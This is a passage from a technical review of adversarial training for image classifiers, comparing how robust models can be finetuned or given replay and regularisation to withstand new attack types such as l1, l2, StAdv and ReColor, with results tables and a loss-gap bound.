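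This comparison favours the robust model in one respect, because that model had already gone through up to 80 epochs of adversarial training. A defender who already has such a model does not need to run those epochs again, so the comparison is still useful in practice. It explains transfer less well, because it does not separate the benefit of robustness to another norm from the benefit of more adversarial training in total. Running E-AT for the same few epochs from random weights would have shown how much the ordinary training contributed.

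Earlier work was more optimistic about ordinary models. Jeddi, Shafiee and Wong (2020), in *A Simple Fine-tuning Is All You Need*, argued that long adversarial training causes networks to overfit, so robustness keeps rising on the training images while it falls on test images. They proposed ordinary training followed by ten epochs of adversarial finetuning, with a learning rate that starts low, rises smoothly and then drops fast. The low initial rate was meant to let the network learn from altered images without losing what it had learned from ordinary ones.

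On CIFAR-10, their finetuned WideResNet-28-10 reached 51.7% robust accuracy under l-infinity, compared with 45.84% for a similar network given full adversarial training. On ImageNet, with a limit of 2/255, a finetuned ResNet-50 reached 43.0%, two points below one given full adversarial training. Another finetuned ResNet-50, whose ordinary training used a collection of around a billion images, reached 50.5%.

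Jeddi and colleagues tested their models only with 20-step PGD, which Croce and Hein note as a caveat. A stronger evaluation would probably lower the figures, and it could lower those of the finetuned models more than the others. Croce and Hein's ordinarily trained ResNet-18 reached only 37.1% under l-infinity after ten epochs of finetuning, but this does not contradict Jeddi and colleagues' result, because the network was smaller, its finetuning was split between two norms, and the attacks were stronger. Ordinary training does seem to help somewhat as preparation. In *RAMP*, Jiang and Singh (2024) put 50 epochs of it before full adversarial training and measured higher robustness to 20-step PGD than without it.

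Ordinary initial training has another drawback for a defender with a deployed model. Dai and colleagues note in their 2025 paper that it leaves the model with a high loss on unknown attacks. The model would then exceed the δ_unknown limit as soon as an attack became known, even if finetuning quickly reduced that loss.

Among robust starting models, the original norm makes a smaller difference. Croce and Hein finetuned each kind of ResNet-18 with E-AT five times and obtained an average union accuracy of 42.2% from the l-infinity model, 40.3% from the l1 model and 39.4% from the l2 model. Finetuning with MAX gives the same order, as does Jiang and Singh's method, which adds a term that pulls together the model's outputs under two attacks and reaches 42.9%, 41.5% and 39.4%.

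This order does not follow union accuracy before finetuning, which is 7.7% for the l-infinity model, 22.0% for the l1 model and 23.1% for the l2 model. Croce and Hein's explanation is that l-infinity is the hardest of the three attacks at these limits, so a model that already resists it has less to learn. Their ImageNet results are consistent with this. On ImageNet, l1 is the hardest attack, and the best ResNet-50 after finetuning is the one first trained for l2. It starts with 14.0% accuracy under l1 and reaches a union accuracy of 23.1%, while two l-infinity models that start with 0.0% under l1 reach 21.7% and 22.6%.

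Finetuning can also start from a model trained outside the l-p family. Perceptual adversarial training limits changes by a learned measure of how different two images look to a person. A ResNet-50 trained this way starts with 27.7% union accuracy, higher than the matching l-infinity and l2 models, and reaches 42.3% after three epochs of E-AT. The l-infinity model reaches 43.4% and the l2 model 41.7%, differences too small to rank the three.

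### Why so little training is enough

The accuracies show that transfer is fast and that starting from a robust model speeds it up, but they don't explain much about how it works. Most of the change happens in the first epoch. The l-infinity ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 goes from 5.0% to 42.8% union accuracy in one epoch and gains only 0.6 points in the next two. Its l-infinity accuracy drops by 4.3 points in the first epoch and by 0.6 in the next two. Models that start from l1 and l2 benefit more from the extra epochs, gaining 2.5 and 2.0 points. On ImageNet, two further epochs add 0.6 points to the l2 ResNet-50.

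Croce and Hein suggest that single-norm models make good starting points because they already have partial robustness to neighbouring norms. This explanation fits l2, where the l-infinity and l1 models both start at around 60% accuracy or more, but it fits l1 less well. Under l1, the l-infinity WideResNet starts at 8.1% and the l2 WideResNet at 34.6%, yet after finetuning on l1 the l-infinity model reaches 70.2% and the l2 model 68.9%. Accuracy under the new attack before finetuning is therefore a poor predictor of accuracy afterwards.

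They also use a geometric argument to prove that, for linear classifiers, robustness to l1 and l-infinity together implies robustness to l2 up to a certain radius, and they conjecture that this holds approximately for neural networks. If the conjecture is right, it explains why E-AT can leave out l2, but not why three epochs are enough for the other two.

Robust training in any norm may produce internal features that small input changes cannot easily disturb, and finetuning may mostly adjust how the network uses them. Croce and Hein did not compare their models' features or weights before and after finetuning, so their results neither confirm nor rule out this explanation.

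Croce and Hein's experiments on MNIST suggest that starting from a robust model can also make a difficult task easier to learn. A small network trained for l2 had 0.0% accuracy under l-infinity attacks, but after five epochs of E-AT its union accuracy averaged 56.2%. E-AT from random weights averaged 50.6%. The finetuning used larger l1 and l-infinity balls than the evaluation did, to protect the model's l2 robustness. Using those larger balls when training from random weights made the result worse, which Croce and Hein tentatively attribute to the difficulty of the task.

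*Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) also finds that pretrained weights make adversarial training more stable, though it studies finetuning for new datasets instead of new attacks. It uses a one-step attack, which takes little compute. Networks trained from scratch on such an attack can overfit to it, as those of Mądry and colleagues did. The paper finds this failure much less common in finetuning, and least common when finetuning changes only a small part of the network.

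*Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, by Wang, Wei and colleagues, contains a simple analysis of how far finetuning can safely move the weights. Suppose a model has adapted to an old attack and now trains only on a new one. Let R be the average of its losses under the two attacks, and let Δθ be the change in its weights. For a small step, the change in R is at most about

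$$\Delta R \;\lesssim\; -\lVert\nabla R\rVert\,\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert\cos\psi \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lambda_{\max}\,\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert^{2}$$

where ψ is the angle between the gradient of R and the gradient of the new attack's loss, and λ_max is the largest curvature of R at the starting weights. The first term is the benefit of moving in a direction that helps on average, and it grows in proportion to the distance. The second is a penalty for curvature, and it grows with the square of the distance. The average loss is therefore sure to fall, within this approximation, as long as ψ is below 90 degrees and

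$$\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert < \frac{2\,\lVert\nabla R\rVert\cos\psi}{\lambda_{\max}}$$

For example, if the gradient length is 2, the cosine is 0.5 and the curvature is 10, the limit on the size of the move is 0.2. A move of 0.1 lowers the average loss by at least 0.05, while a move of 0.3 could raise it by as much as 0.15.

At the start of finetuning, the new attack causes most of the loss and will usually dominate the gradient of the average, which makes ψ small and a short move safe. This would explain why robustness improves quickly in the first epoch and why cutting the learning rate afterwards helps. But a real run takes hundreds of steps, and the gradients and curvature change along the way. The analysis also concerns the average loss, which can fall while union accuracy gets worse.

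### Replications and failures

Jiang and Singh repeated E-AT finetuning on many of the same starting models and tested the finetuned models with the full AutoAttack on every test image. On CIFAR-10, all five l-infinity models were within two points of the original figures, and the WideResNet-70-16 reached a union accuracy of 51.6%.

On ImageNet, the repeated runs are weaker, at 23.4% instead of 26.7% for XCiT-S and 17.8% instead of 21.7% for the ResNet-50. Nearly all of the shortfall is under l1, where the accuracies are about five points lower, while XCiT-S is 1.7 points better under l-infinity. This pattern would fit models that moved less from their starting points. Jiang and Singh list lower initial learning rates than Croce and Hein, half as high for the ResNet-50 and a fifth as high for XCiT-S, which may be the cause if they also used these rates for E-AT. The stricter evaluation may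 also have contributed.

The gap that finetuning has to close has not narrowed in recent models. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* includes a network trained for l-infinity robustness that reaches 46.71% accuracy under l-infinity attack and 4.88% under l1 attack.

Later work extends quick finetuning to more varied attacks, usually with more epochs. Dai and colleagues use ten epochs to adapt models to StAdv and ReColor. Wang and colleagues also use ten, with a set of 21 attacks that includes the three norms, blur, fog and JPEG compression. Their starting model, a ResNet-18 trained for l-infinity on CIFAR-10, has an average robust accuracy of 33.5% over the set. Finetuning raises this to between 51.2% and 52.1% with all six methods they compare, including SAT, AVG and E-AT. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the average rises from 40.2% to between 53.0% and 57.8%.

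These averages give the three norms half of the weight on CIFAR-10 and could hide a complete failure against one of the other attacks. Wang and colleagues also adjusted the strengths of the 18 attacks outside the l-p family until the starting model scored between 20% and 60% on most of them. The model therefore never had to learn to resist an attack that almost always beat it at the start, as StAdv did with the l2 model of Dai and colleagues, which started at 2.08%.

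In the same study, Wang and colleagues finetuned a model on one attack after another, for three epochs each, and measured the change in robust accuracy under every attack. Training on an l-p attack improved robustness to most other attacks, but training on most non-l-p attacks reduced robustness to l-p attacks. Summed over all pairs of attacks, the changes were a net loss. Training on Pixel, a non-l-p attack, even lowered the model's accuracy under Pixel itself.

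Three epochs were enough for Croce and Hein, so the number of epochs cannot be the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues blame how far the weights move when the model trains against only one attack for several epochs. Their learning rate, which stayed at 0.1 throughout their main experiments, may have made this worse. It was twice Croce and Hein's highest starting value and 200 times the final rate of a three-epoch run that starts at 0.05. At 0.1, accuracy on SVHN fluctuated strongly for the first six epochs, which is longer than an entire CIFAR-10 finetuning run by Croce and Hein.

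## Which attacks and examples to finetune on

The simplest option is to finetune on only the newest attack. Dai and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a sequence of four attacks. They trained a WideResNet-28-10 against l2, then finetuned it on StAdv, l-infinity and ReColor in turn, for ten epochs each. The finetuning learning rate was 0.001, a hundredth of the rate in Wang, Wei and colleagues' main experiments. The table gives accuracies in percent.

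| Latest training | l2 | StAdv | l-infinity | ReColor | Union of known attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l2 (initial) | 69.7 | 2.08 | 28.41 | 44.94 | 69.7 |
| StAdv | 45.45 | 54.5 | 6.09 | 41.98 | 41.05 |
| l-infinity | 70.53 | 11.17 | 41.63 | 63.46 | 7.95 |
| ReColor | 66.47 | 3.93 | 29.6 | 69.03 | 2.49 |

Each round of finetuning makes the model more robust to the attack used in that round, but after gaining robustness to StAdv, the model loses most of it in the next round. Thirty epochs of finetuning raised union accuracy over all four attacks by little more than one percentage point from the initial model's 1.24%.

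### What the losses reveal about similarity

Finetuning on StAdv lowers l2 accuracy by 24 points. Finetuning on l-infinity then restores it to 70.53%, slightly above its original level, without using any l2 attacks. Both norms limit how far pixel values may change, so training against one plausibly helps against the other. StAdv moves pixels instead. Near a sharp edge, even a small shift can change a pixel's value by much more than 8/255, the largest change l-infinity training allows.

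The finetuned model must have kept some of its initial l2 training through the StAdv round, even though its l2 accuracy was low at that point. A model that Dai and colleagues trained against l-infinity from random weights reached only 59.48% under l2, eleven points less than the finetuned model, so similarity between the two norms does not fully explain the later recovery in l2 accuracy.

A second sequence, l-infinity followed by StAdv, ReColor and l2, has the same pattern in reverse. Accuracy under l-infinity falls from 51.44% to 31.14% and then to 25.27%, but finetuning on l2 brings it back to 44.93%. Initial training on l2 alone gives only 28.41% under l-infinity. StAdv accuracy recovers only from 12.77% to 18.06% in the last round.

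Robustness to one attack can also transfer to another without transferring back. In a separate experiment, Dai and colleagues trained one model against StAdv and another against Elastic, both of which warp the image. The StAdv model had 76.02% accuracy under Elastic, but the Elastic model had only 7.5% under StAdv. A defender therefore can't judge from the descriptions of two attacks whether finetuning on one will protect against the other. Dai and colleagues suggest developing a measure of similarity between attacks, which would help a defender decide whether to finetune or retrain from scratch.

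### Forgetting or conflict

A finetuned model may lose robustness to an old attack because no model can resist both attacks well, as in Tramèr and Boneh's artificial task, or because finetuning moved it away from a better model. One can distinguish these cases by looking for a model that does better under both attacks.

Dai and colleagues also finetuned the same l2 model with MAX on l2 and StAdv together, which gave higher accuracy under both attacks than finetuning on StAdv alone: 57.07% against 45.45% under l2, and 58.67% against 54.5% under StAdv. About half of the 24-point drop under l2 was therefore avoidable. The other half may reflect a real conflict between the two attacks or a weakness that the available training methods share. Training from scratch with AVG gave higher l2 accuracy, 62.17%, but reached only 50.92% under StAdv.

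In the l-infinity round, almost all of the accuracy lost under StAdv was avoidable. Finetuning on l-infinity alone gave 41.63% accuracy under l-infinity and 11.17% under StAdv, while a model trained from scratch on randomly sampled attacks had 42.12% and 47.35%.

Dai and colleagues make this argument with their second sequence of attacks. After finetuning on StAdv alone, the l-infinity model falls to 31.14% accuracy under l-infinity attacks. Four of the five comparison models, which were trained from scratch or finetuned with earlier attacks included, keep at least 40%. They state that all five do, but AVG from scratch reaches only 30.05%. An objective that balances the attacks badly can therefore reduce robustness as much as forgetting does, but the other four models show that the loss was avoidable.

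In continual learning, where a model learns tasks one after another, such losses are called catastrophic forgetting. The data from earlier tasks may no longer be available in that setting. Dai and colleagues consider forgetting a smaller obstacle here, because a defender who still has the training images and the code of an old attack can generate new altered images at any time. Including old attacks in finetuning is called replay.

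### Rules for replay

Replay requires a rule for dividing the training among the known attacks. MAX and random sampling work as they do in training from scratch. Croce and Hein introduced error-weighted sampling for the two attacks in E-AT, and Dai and colleagues extended it to any number. The probability of drawing attack k is

$$p_k = \frac{e_k}{\sum_{j} e_j}$$

where e_k is a running average of the model's error under attack k. Croce and Hein use the share of attacked training images that the model gets wrong and restart the averages at every epoch. The program updates an average only when it draws that attack for training anyway, so the rule needs no extra attack runs.

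In an invented example, the current errors are 30% under l2, 90% under StAdv and 60% under l-infinity. Each attack's probability is its share of the 180% total, which gives 1/6 for l2, 1/2 for StAdv and 1/3 for l-infinity. The program uses these probabilities to pick one attack for each batch. If it picks StAdv, it runs StAdv on all the images in the batch, updates the weights once and includes the batch's error in the StAdv average. The other two averages stay the same. If the StAdv error later falls to 45% while the other errors remain unchanged, its probability falls to 45/135, or one third.

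Croce and Hein weight the attacks this way because the attack with the highest error mostly determines the union error. The rule only approximates each attack's effect on the union error, because it uses each attack's error separately. Suppose l2 has an error of 30%, but every image that fails under l2 also fails under l-infinity. Removing l2 would not change the union error, yet l2 would still receive its share of the batches. MAX avoids this by choosing the attack for each image.

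Dai and colleagues compared MAX and error-weighted sampling without regularisation on the sequence that starts with l2. The table shows union accuracy over the attacks known at each step.

| Newest attack | Newest attack only | Error-weighted | MAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| StAdv | 41.05 | 48.13 | 51.32 |
| l-infinity | 7.95 | 28.96 | 35.18 |
| ReColor | 2.49 | 29.44 | 36.02 |

Both rules prevent the collapse that follows finetuning on the newest attack alone. The gap between MAX and error-weighted sampling grows from 3.2 points with two known attacks to 6.6 with four, and StAdv accounts for much of it. After the last step, the MAX model has 57.53% accuracy under StAdv and the error-weighted model has 44.81%, while their accuracies under l-infinity are within two points of each other.

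MAX also runs more attacks per update, so part of its advantage could come from the extra computation. In Dai and colleagues' longer runs with three known attacks, 25 epochs of error-weighted finetuning take slightly less time than ten epochs of MAX and reach 32.54%, compared with 35.18% for MAX. By this rough comparison, the extra epochs close less than 60% of the gap to MAX.

How Dai and colleagues chose the final models may also have helped MAX. For MAX, they kept the epoch with the best union accuracy, but they judged the error-weighted runs on randomly sampled attacks. They also don't report how much results varied between repeated runs, although a six-point gap is much larger than the run-to-run variation in Croce and Hein's experiments.

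The choice of rule matters less for the three norms. Croce and Hein took three ResNet-18s, each trained against a different norm, and finetuned each one for three epochs with every method. The union accuracies below are averages of five runs, with standard deviations between 0.2 and 0.8 points.

| Method | l-infinity start | l2 start | l1 start |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT (random sampling) | 41.0 | 37.2 | 38.2 |
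| AVG | 40.6 | 36.8 | 38.5 |
| MAX | 42.2 | 40.0 | 41.5 |
| MSD | 42.6 | 39.0 | 41.5 |
| E-AT, equal probabilities | 42.2 | 38.9 | 39.6 |
| E-AT, error-weighted | 42.2 | 39.4 | 40.3 |

All six methods score within two points of each other when the starting model already resists l-infinity, the hardest attack at these limits. With the other two starting models, MAX beats SAT by about three points. Those models start with 29.8% and 22.0% accuracy under l-infinity, and MAX trains on l-infinity more often than SAT. Starting from the l1 model, MAX reaches 42.7% accuracy under l-infinity and SAT reaches 38.4%.

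Weighting by error makes no difference when finetuning starts from the l-infinity model, and adds 0.5 to 0.7 points when it starts from the other two. Those gains are about the size of the variation between runs. One probable reason for the small effect is that the weighted probabilities soon become nearly equal. Before finetuning, the l-infinity model has a test error of 51.9% under l-infinity and 92.3% under l1. If the training errors are similar, the program draws l1 for about 64% of the first batches. After finetuning, the test errors are 55.7% under l-infinity and 51.3% under l1, so the program would draw l1 for about 48% of batches.

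The l1 model is less balanced. Weighting the batches by its test errors assigns about 66% of them to l-infinity at first and still 57% at the end. This model also gains the most from the weighting. Croce and Hein suggest that training more often on the hardest attack is important when the initial model is not robust to it.

They expected the weighting to matter more on ImageNet, where finetuning lasts only one epoch, but they did not test equal probabilities there. Finetuning the l-infinity ResNet-50 gave a union accuracy of 21.7% with E-AT and 19.4% with SAT, and finetuning the l2 one gave 23.1% and 21.1%. This comparison does not isolate the weighting, because SAT also trains on l2 attacks and E-AT does not. Even so, when both started from the l-infinity model, E-AT was more accurate than SAT under l2 attacks, with 41.1% compared with 38.8%.

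### Attacks that can be left out

E-AT can omit l2 attacks because robustness to l1 and l-infinity attacks may already imply robustness to l2. The implication holds exactly for a linear classifier, which classifies an image by the sign of a weighted sum of its pixel values.

The convex hull of the l1 and l-infinity balls contains every input that either attacker can reach, along with all weighted averages of those inputs. A linear classifier's score at a weighted average of inputs is the same weighted average of their scores. So if the scores throughout both balls are on the correct side of zero, the scores throughout the hull are too, and any l2 ball that fits inside the hull is safe.

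The hull can be much larger than the two balls together. For an image with only two pixel values, an l-infinity limit of 1 and an l1 limit of 1.5, the l-infinity ball is a square with corners at (±1, ±1). The l1 ball is a diamond whose tips stick out of the square's sides, 1.5 from the centre. Neither ball covers the notches beside these tips. The deepest point of one notch is (1, 0.5), so the largest circle that fits inside the two balls together has a radius of √1.25, or about 1.12. The hull fills that notch by joining the tip at (1.5, 0) to the corner at (1, 1) with a straight line. The largest circle that fits inside the hull touches this line and has a radius of about 1.34.

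With d pixel values and limits ε₁ and ε_∞, the largest l2 radii are

$$r_{\text{union}} = \sqrt{\varepsilon_\infty^2 + \frac{(\varepsilon_1-\varepsilon_\infty)^2}{d-1}} \qquad r_{\text{hull}} = \frac{\varepsilon_1}{\sqrt{\varepsilon_1/\varepsilon_\infty - \alpha + \alpha^2}}$$

where α is the fractional part of ε₁/ε_∞. For CIFAR-10, d is 3,072, ε₁ is 12 and ε_∞ is 8/255. The first radius is about 0.22, because an attacker can leave both balls cheaply by changing one value by just over 8/255 and spreading the rest of the l1 budget thinly over the others. The second is about 0.61 (Croce and Hein print 0.6178, but their formula gives 0.614). The usual l2 limit is 0.5. Robustness inside the two balls alone would not guarantee it, but for a linear classifier the hull does.

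The same result can be checked with a little algebra. Let w be the vector of weights and m the distance of the image's score from zero. An l-infinity attacker can move the score by at most ε_∞‖w‖₁, by changing every value by the full limit. An l1 attacker can move it by at most ε₁‖w‖_∞, by spending the whole budget on the value with the largest weight. If neither attacker can change the decision, both quantities are below m. Each squared weight is at most its own size times the largest weight, so

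$$\lVert w\rVert_2^2 \;\le\; \lVert w\rVert_\infty\,\lVert w\rVert_1 \;<\; \frac{m^2}{\varepsilon_1\,\varepsilon_\infty}$$

An l2 attacker with limit ε₂ can move the score by at most ε₂‖w‖₂, which is below m whenever ε₂ is at most √(ε₁ε_∞). For CIFAR-10, √(ε₁ε_∞) is also about 0.61. For ImageNet, with ε₁ = 255 and ε_∞ = 4/255, it is 2, which is the l2 limit that Croce and Hein use there.

A neural network is not linear, so its score inside a notch could drop even if it is high throughout both balls. Networks with the common ReLU activation are piecewise linear, and Croce and Hein treat the result as a rule of thumb for them. To test it, they finetuned the l-infinity ResNet-18 with several pairs of limits, from 16/255 and 6 to 4/255 and 24. The two limits had the same product in every pair, so the l2 robustness predicted from the hull was the same for all of them. Predictions based on the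 balls alone would range from 0.13 to 0.44 across the pairs. The measured l2 robustness was similar for every pair, which matches the prediction from the hull, apart from small drops that Croce and Hein link to lower clean accuracy.

This is consistent with the training logs of other methods, in which MAX almost never selects l2 and MSD rarely takes an l2 step. But the argument depends on the limits. If the defender must withstand l2 changes of up to 1.0 while the other two limits stay the same, the hull no longer contains the l2 ball, and there is no reason to leave l2 out.

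Attacks such as StAdv and ReColor do not fit this geometry, but a defender can test whether a new attack needs any training by measuring how much it lowers the current model's union accuracy. In Dai and colleagues' experiments, a defender could reasonably have skipped two of the updates. The first is for l2, the last attack to appear in their second sequence. The model finetuned with MAX has a union accuracy of 41.21% over the three earlier attacks and 41.20% once l2 is added to the test. Finetuning with l2 included raises it only to 41.48%. The second is for ReColor in the first sequence, which lowers the MAX model's union accuracy from 35.18% to 34.83%.

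Leaving an attack out of training might also make error-weighted sampling more efficient. Judging by the error-weighted model's test errors at the end of the first sequence, about 17% of batches go to l2 and 18% to ReColor. Using those batches for StAdv and l-infinity instead could raise union accuracy, although Dai and colleagues did not try it. The defender would still have to test the omitted attacks after every update, because later finetuning could remove the robustness that made them safe to omit.

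### When earlier attacks cannot be regenerated

A defender can't replay an old attack without access to the attack or the data it altered. Zhou and Hua (2024), in *Defense without Forgetting*, say privacy and legal restrictions may prevent this access. Their method, anisotropic and isotropic replay (AIR), uses the previous model in place of the missing attacks.

AIR keeps a frozen copy of the model from before the update. For each batch, it generates images with the new attack and trains on them as usual. It then makes two further sets of images from the attacked ones. For the first, it adds random noise and applies random rotations, crops, flips and erasures, which partly destroy the pattern specific to the new attack. For the second, it blends pairs of attacked images, with between 30% and 70% of each pair coming from the first image. On both sets, AIR penalises the new model for giving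 different class probabilities from the frozen one. The full loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{AIR}} = L_{\mathrm{AT}} + \lambda_{\mathrm{SD}}\,(L_{\mathrm{IR}} + L_{\mathrm{AR}}) + \lambda_{\mathrm{Reg}}\,L_{\mathrm{Reg}}$$

L_AT is the ordinary adversarial training loss, L_IR and L_AR are the penalties on the noisy and blended images, and L_Reg penalizes differences between the new model's outputs for an attacked image and its noisy version. The λ values set the weight of each term.

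Images altered by the old and new attacks all lie close to the same originals, so if the two models agree near the new attacked images, they may also agree on images that the old attack would have produced. This is most plausible when the attacks are similar, and Zhou and Hua mostly tested it on attacks that share a threat model. Their sequences consist of unaltered images, FGSM and PGD. FGSM takes one large gradient step while PGD takes several small ones, and on CIFAR-10 both search the same l-infinity ball of radius 8/255.

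The table shows their CIFAR-10 results for two attacks in either order. Joint training uses both attacks together.

| Order | Method | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, then PGD | Plain finetuning | 34.90 | 35.21 |
| | AIR | 53.39 | 44.12 |
| PGD, then FGSM | Plain finetuning | 60.24 | 17.14 |
| | AIR | 52.26 | 43.00 |
| Both together | Joint training | 49.81 | 42.56 |

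In the second order, PGD then FGSM, AIR preserves almost all of the PGD robustness that plain finetuning loses, but its FGSM accuracy is eight points lower. Freezing the network's features before the FGSM update is much simpler and does nearly as well under PGD, with 42.51% accuracy, but FGSM accuracy is then only 44.54%. Elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks, keeps only 24.44% accuracy under PGD.

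These figures need some caution. Plain finetuning in the first order gives lower accuracy under FGSM than under PGD, which is odd because PGD is the stronger attack. Zhou and Hua tested only with FGSM and PGD, not with the varied attacks in AutoAttack.

The most forgetting occurs when a PGD-trained model is finetuned on FGSM. A defender has no reason to do this, because the model has already been trained on stronger attacks from the same ball. Finetuning on FGSM probably causes the overfitting to a one-step attack that Mądry and colleagues observed. Zhou and Hua also suggest that training on easy attacks makes overfitting more likely.

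In one small experiment, Zhou and Hua change the threat model, but only by resizing the l-infinity ball. They give the limit as 8/255 for the strong attack and 80/255 for the weak one, presumably having swapped the numbers. When a model is trained on the strong attack and then the weak one, its accuracy under the strong attack is 10.89% with plain finetuning and 29.09% with AIR. Zhou and Hua do not test a move from l-infinity to l1 or StAdv, where the old and new attacks produce very different images.

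### When only a few examples exist

A defender may also have examples of a new attack without the code that made them. *Continual Adversarial Defense* (Wang, Ling and colleagues, 2023) describes a system, CAD, for this situation. The defender knows one initial attack fully and can use it on the whole training set. For each later attack, the defender receives only K altered images per class with their correct labels, collected by web crawlers, a security team or users. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, K = 10 would give the defender 100 images, for example. With the attack's code, the defender could alter all 50,000 training images again in every epoch.

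Finetuning a whole network on 100 images would quickly overfit. CAD therefore trains a separate defence model on the initial attack, then freezes all of it except the final classification layer. For each new attack, it adds one new output per class to that layer and trains only the added part. If there are ten classes, numbered from 0, and "cat" is class 3, a cat altered by the second new attack gets the label 23. At test time, CAD divides the predicted label by ten and keeps the remainder, so 3, 13 and 23 all count as "cat".

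CAD also prepares for these additions during initial training by including unused "virtual" classes. It makes artificial training examples for them by mixing the internal features of images from different classes. This pushes the real classes closer together in the feature space and leaves room for later attacks.

CAD also selects its examples by removing, before each update, the images that the defence model already classifies correctly. It does this because some attacks resemble earlier ones and old attacks can return. This applies the reasoning behind error-weighted sampling to individual images. To limit forgetting, CAD stores one feature vector, called a prototype, for each class under each attack, and replays the prototypes instead of old images. A ten-class system needs only 60 prototypes after an initial attack and five later ones.

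For each input, a small additional model sets the relative weight given to the defence model and the original classifier. This is meant to preserve accuracy on unaltered images by relying mainly on the original classifier, which was trained for them.

The protection is weaker than that of adversarial training in one important respect. Wang, Ling and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the original classifier's architecture and training data but not the defence, so their attacks target the original classifier and do not adapt as the defence model changes. An attacker who learned about the defence could attack the combined system directly. Accuracy in this setting is not comparable with the robust accuracies above, where the attack always targets the model under test.

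According to Dai and colleagues, the attacks in CAD's sequences also all use the l-infinity threat model and differ only in how they search for adversarial examples within it. Like most of the AIR experiments, these sequences therefore test a defence against new search algorithms, not against new sets of permitted changes.

### The order of attacks

The order in which attacks appear can affect the result even when the final list is the same. In Zhou and Hua's experiments, forgetting was worse when an easy attack followed a hard one. Dai and colleagues' two sequences use the same four attacks in different orders, and the table shows the union accuracy over all four after the last round of finetuning. ImageNette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

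| Dataset | First attack | Newest attack only | Error-weighted | MAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | l2 | 2.49 | 29.44 | 36.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity | 15.78 | 37.23 | 41.48 |
| CIFAR-100 | l2 | 1.42 | 10.57 | 14.55 |
| CIFAR-100 | l-infinity | 9.92 | 15.83 | 18.61 |
| ImageNette | l2 | 22.55 | 36.31 | 41.40 |
| ImageNette | l-infinity | 50.29 | 50.55 | 54.19 |

Starting with l-infinity gives a higher union accuracy than starting with l2 in every column. With MAX, the difference is 5.5 points on CIFAR-10, 4.1 on CIFAR-100 and 12.8 on ImageNette. But the two sequences differ in both their first attack and the order of the others, so the results do not isolate the effect of order. The first attack gets 100 epochs of training to itself, while later ones get ten epochs per round and usually share them, so starting with l-infinity gives the longest training to the attack that limits union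 accuracy most. At the end of the CIFAR-10 sequences, the MAX model that started with l-infinity has 44.21% accuracy under that attack, and the one that started with l2 has 37.77%.

On ImageNette, the l-infinity model already had a union accuracy of 50.32% over all four attacks before any finetuning, and its accuracy under StAdv alone was 61.32%. Three rounds of finetuning on only the newest attack left union accuracy about the same, at 50.29%, while MAX raised it by almost four points.

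A defender who knows of several attacks before the initial training can choose which to start with. Dai and colleagues describe the best choice as an open question, but their CIFAR-10 experiments offer some guidance. They trained a separate model against each of twelve attacks and tested every model on all twelve. The l-infinity model had the highest average accuracy, 48.66%, followed by the models trained on l2 (44.25%) and on an attack based on JPEG compression (42.3%). The StAdv model reached 34.24%, and the model trained on artificial snow reached 20.83%. The l-infinity model's union accuracy over the twelve attacks was only 1.31%, and none of the other models exceeded 0.1%.

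## Regularisation that protects robustness to earlier attacks

To protect robustness to an earlier attack, regularisation adds a penalty to the training loss, whereas replay runs that attack again during finetuning. The penalty can discourage the model from changing its outputs when an attacker alters an image. Dai and colleagues use such a penalty in the initial training, when the defender knows only one attack, and in each round of finetuning. They base it on a theorem that relates a model's losses under two attacks to how far each attack can move the model's outputs.

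### A bound on the gap between two attacks

For an image x, a classifier h produces a vector h(x) with one number per class and picks the class with the largest number. If attack k can turn x into any image in the set T_k(x), the furthest it can move this vector is

$$r_k(x) = \max_{x' \in T_k(x)} \lVert h(x') - h(x)\rVert_2$$

Let L₁(h) and L₂(h) be the model's expected losses under two attacks, numbered so that L₁ is at least as large as L₂. The theorem assumes that the loss is Lipschitz, meaning that moving the outputs by some distance changes the loss by at most M₁ times that distance. It also assumes that the loss always lies between 0 and M₂. For n images drawn independently, the following then holds with probability at least 1 − ρ:

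$$L_1(h) - L_2(h) \;\le\; \frac{M_1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(r_1(x_i) + r_2(x_i)\big) + D, \qquad D = M_2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\rho)}{2n}}$$

The proof starts with a single image. Let x′ and x″ be its worst versions under attacks 1 and 2. By the Lipschitz assumption, their losses differ by at most M₁‖h(x′) − h(x″)‖₂. By the triangle inequality, the direct distance from h(x′) to h(x″) is no longer than the route through h(x), so

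$$\lVert h(x') - h(x'')\rVert_2 \;\le\; \lVert h(x') - h(x)\rVert_2 + \lVert h(x'') - h(x)\rVert_2 \;\le\; r_1(x) + r_2(x)$$

Averaging over the n images gives the first term of the bound. The term D accounts for using n images instead of all possible images. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of n independent, bounded quantities is likely to be from its expected value. Here, each quantity is the difference between an image's two losses.

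As a made-up example, suppose l2 attacks can move the outputs by 0.3 on average and StAdv attacks by 0.9. For cross-entropy, the usual training loss, M₁ is √2, so the two losses differ by at most about 1.7 + D.

The published D should be twice as large unless one attack's set contains the other's, because the difference between two losses can lie anywhere from −M₂ to M₂. With 10,000 images and ρ = 5%, this correction raises D from 1.4% to 2.7% of M₂, which hardly affects the argument.

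A corollary gives the same upper bound on the gap between the union loss and the clean loss. The worst image over both sets lies in one of them, so it changes the outputs by at most the larger of r₁ and r₂, which is at most their sum.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem concerns one fixed model, but forgetting is the difference in loss under an old attack between the models before and after finetuning. Dai and colleagues list extending the theorem to this difference as future work.

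A small gap also does not imply a low loss. A classifier that gives the same outputs for every image has a gap of zero, but it is wrong 90% of the time on CIFAR-10. Dividing all of a model's outputs by ten also reduces the bound, without changing any decision. The cross-entropy term counteracts this during training, because less confident correct answers have a higher loss.

The two assumptions are also hard to meet together. Cross-entropy is Lipschitz but unbounded. The 0–1 loss, which determines accuracy, is bounded but not Lipschitz because it jumps at the decision boundary, so the theorem does not directly bound a difference in accuracy.

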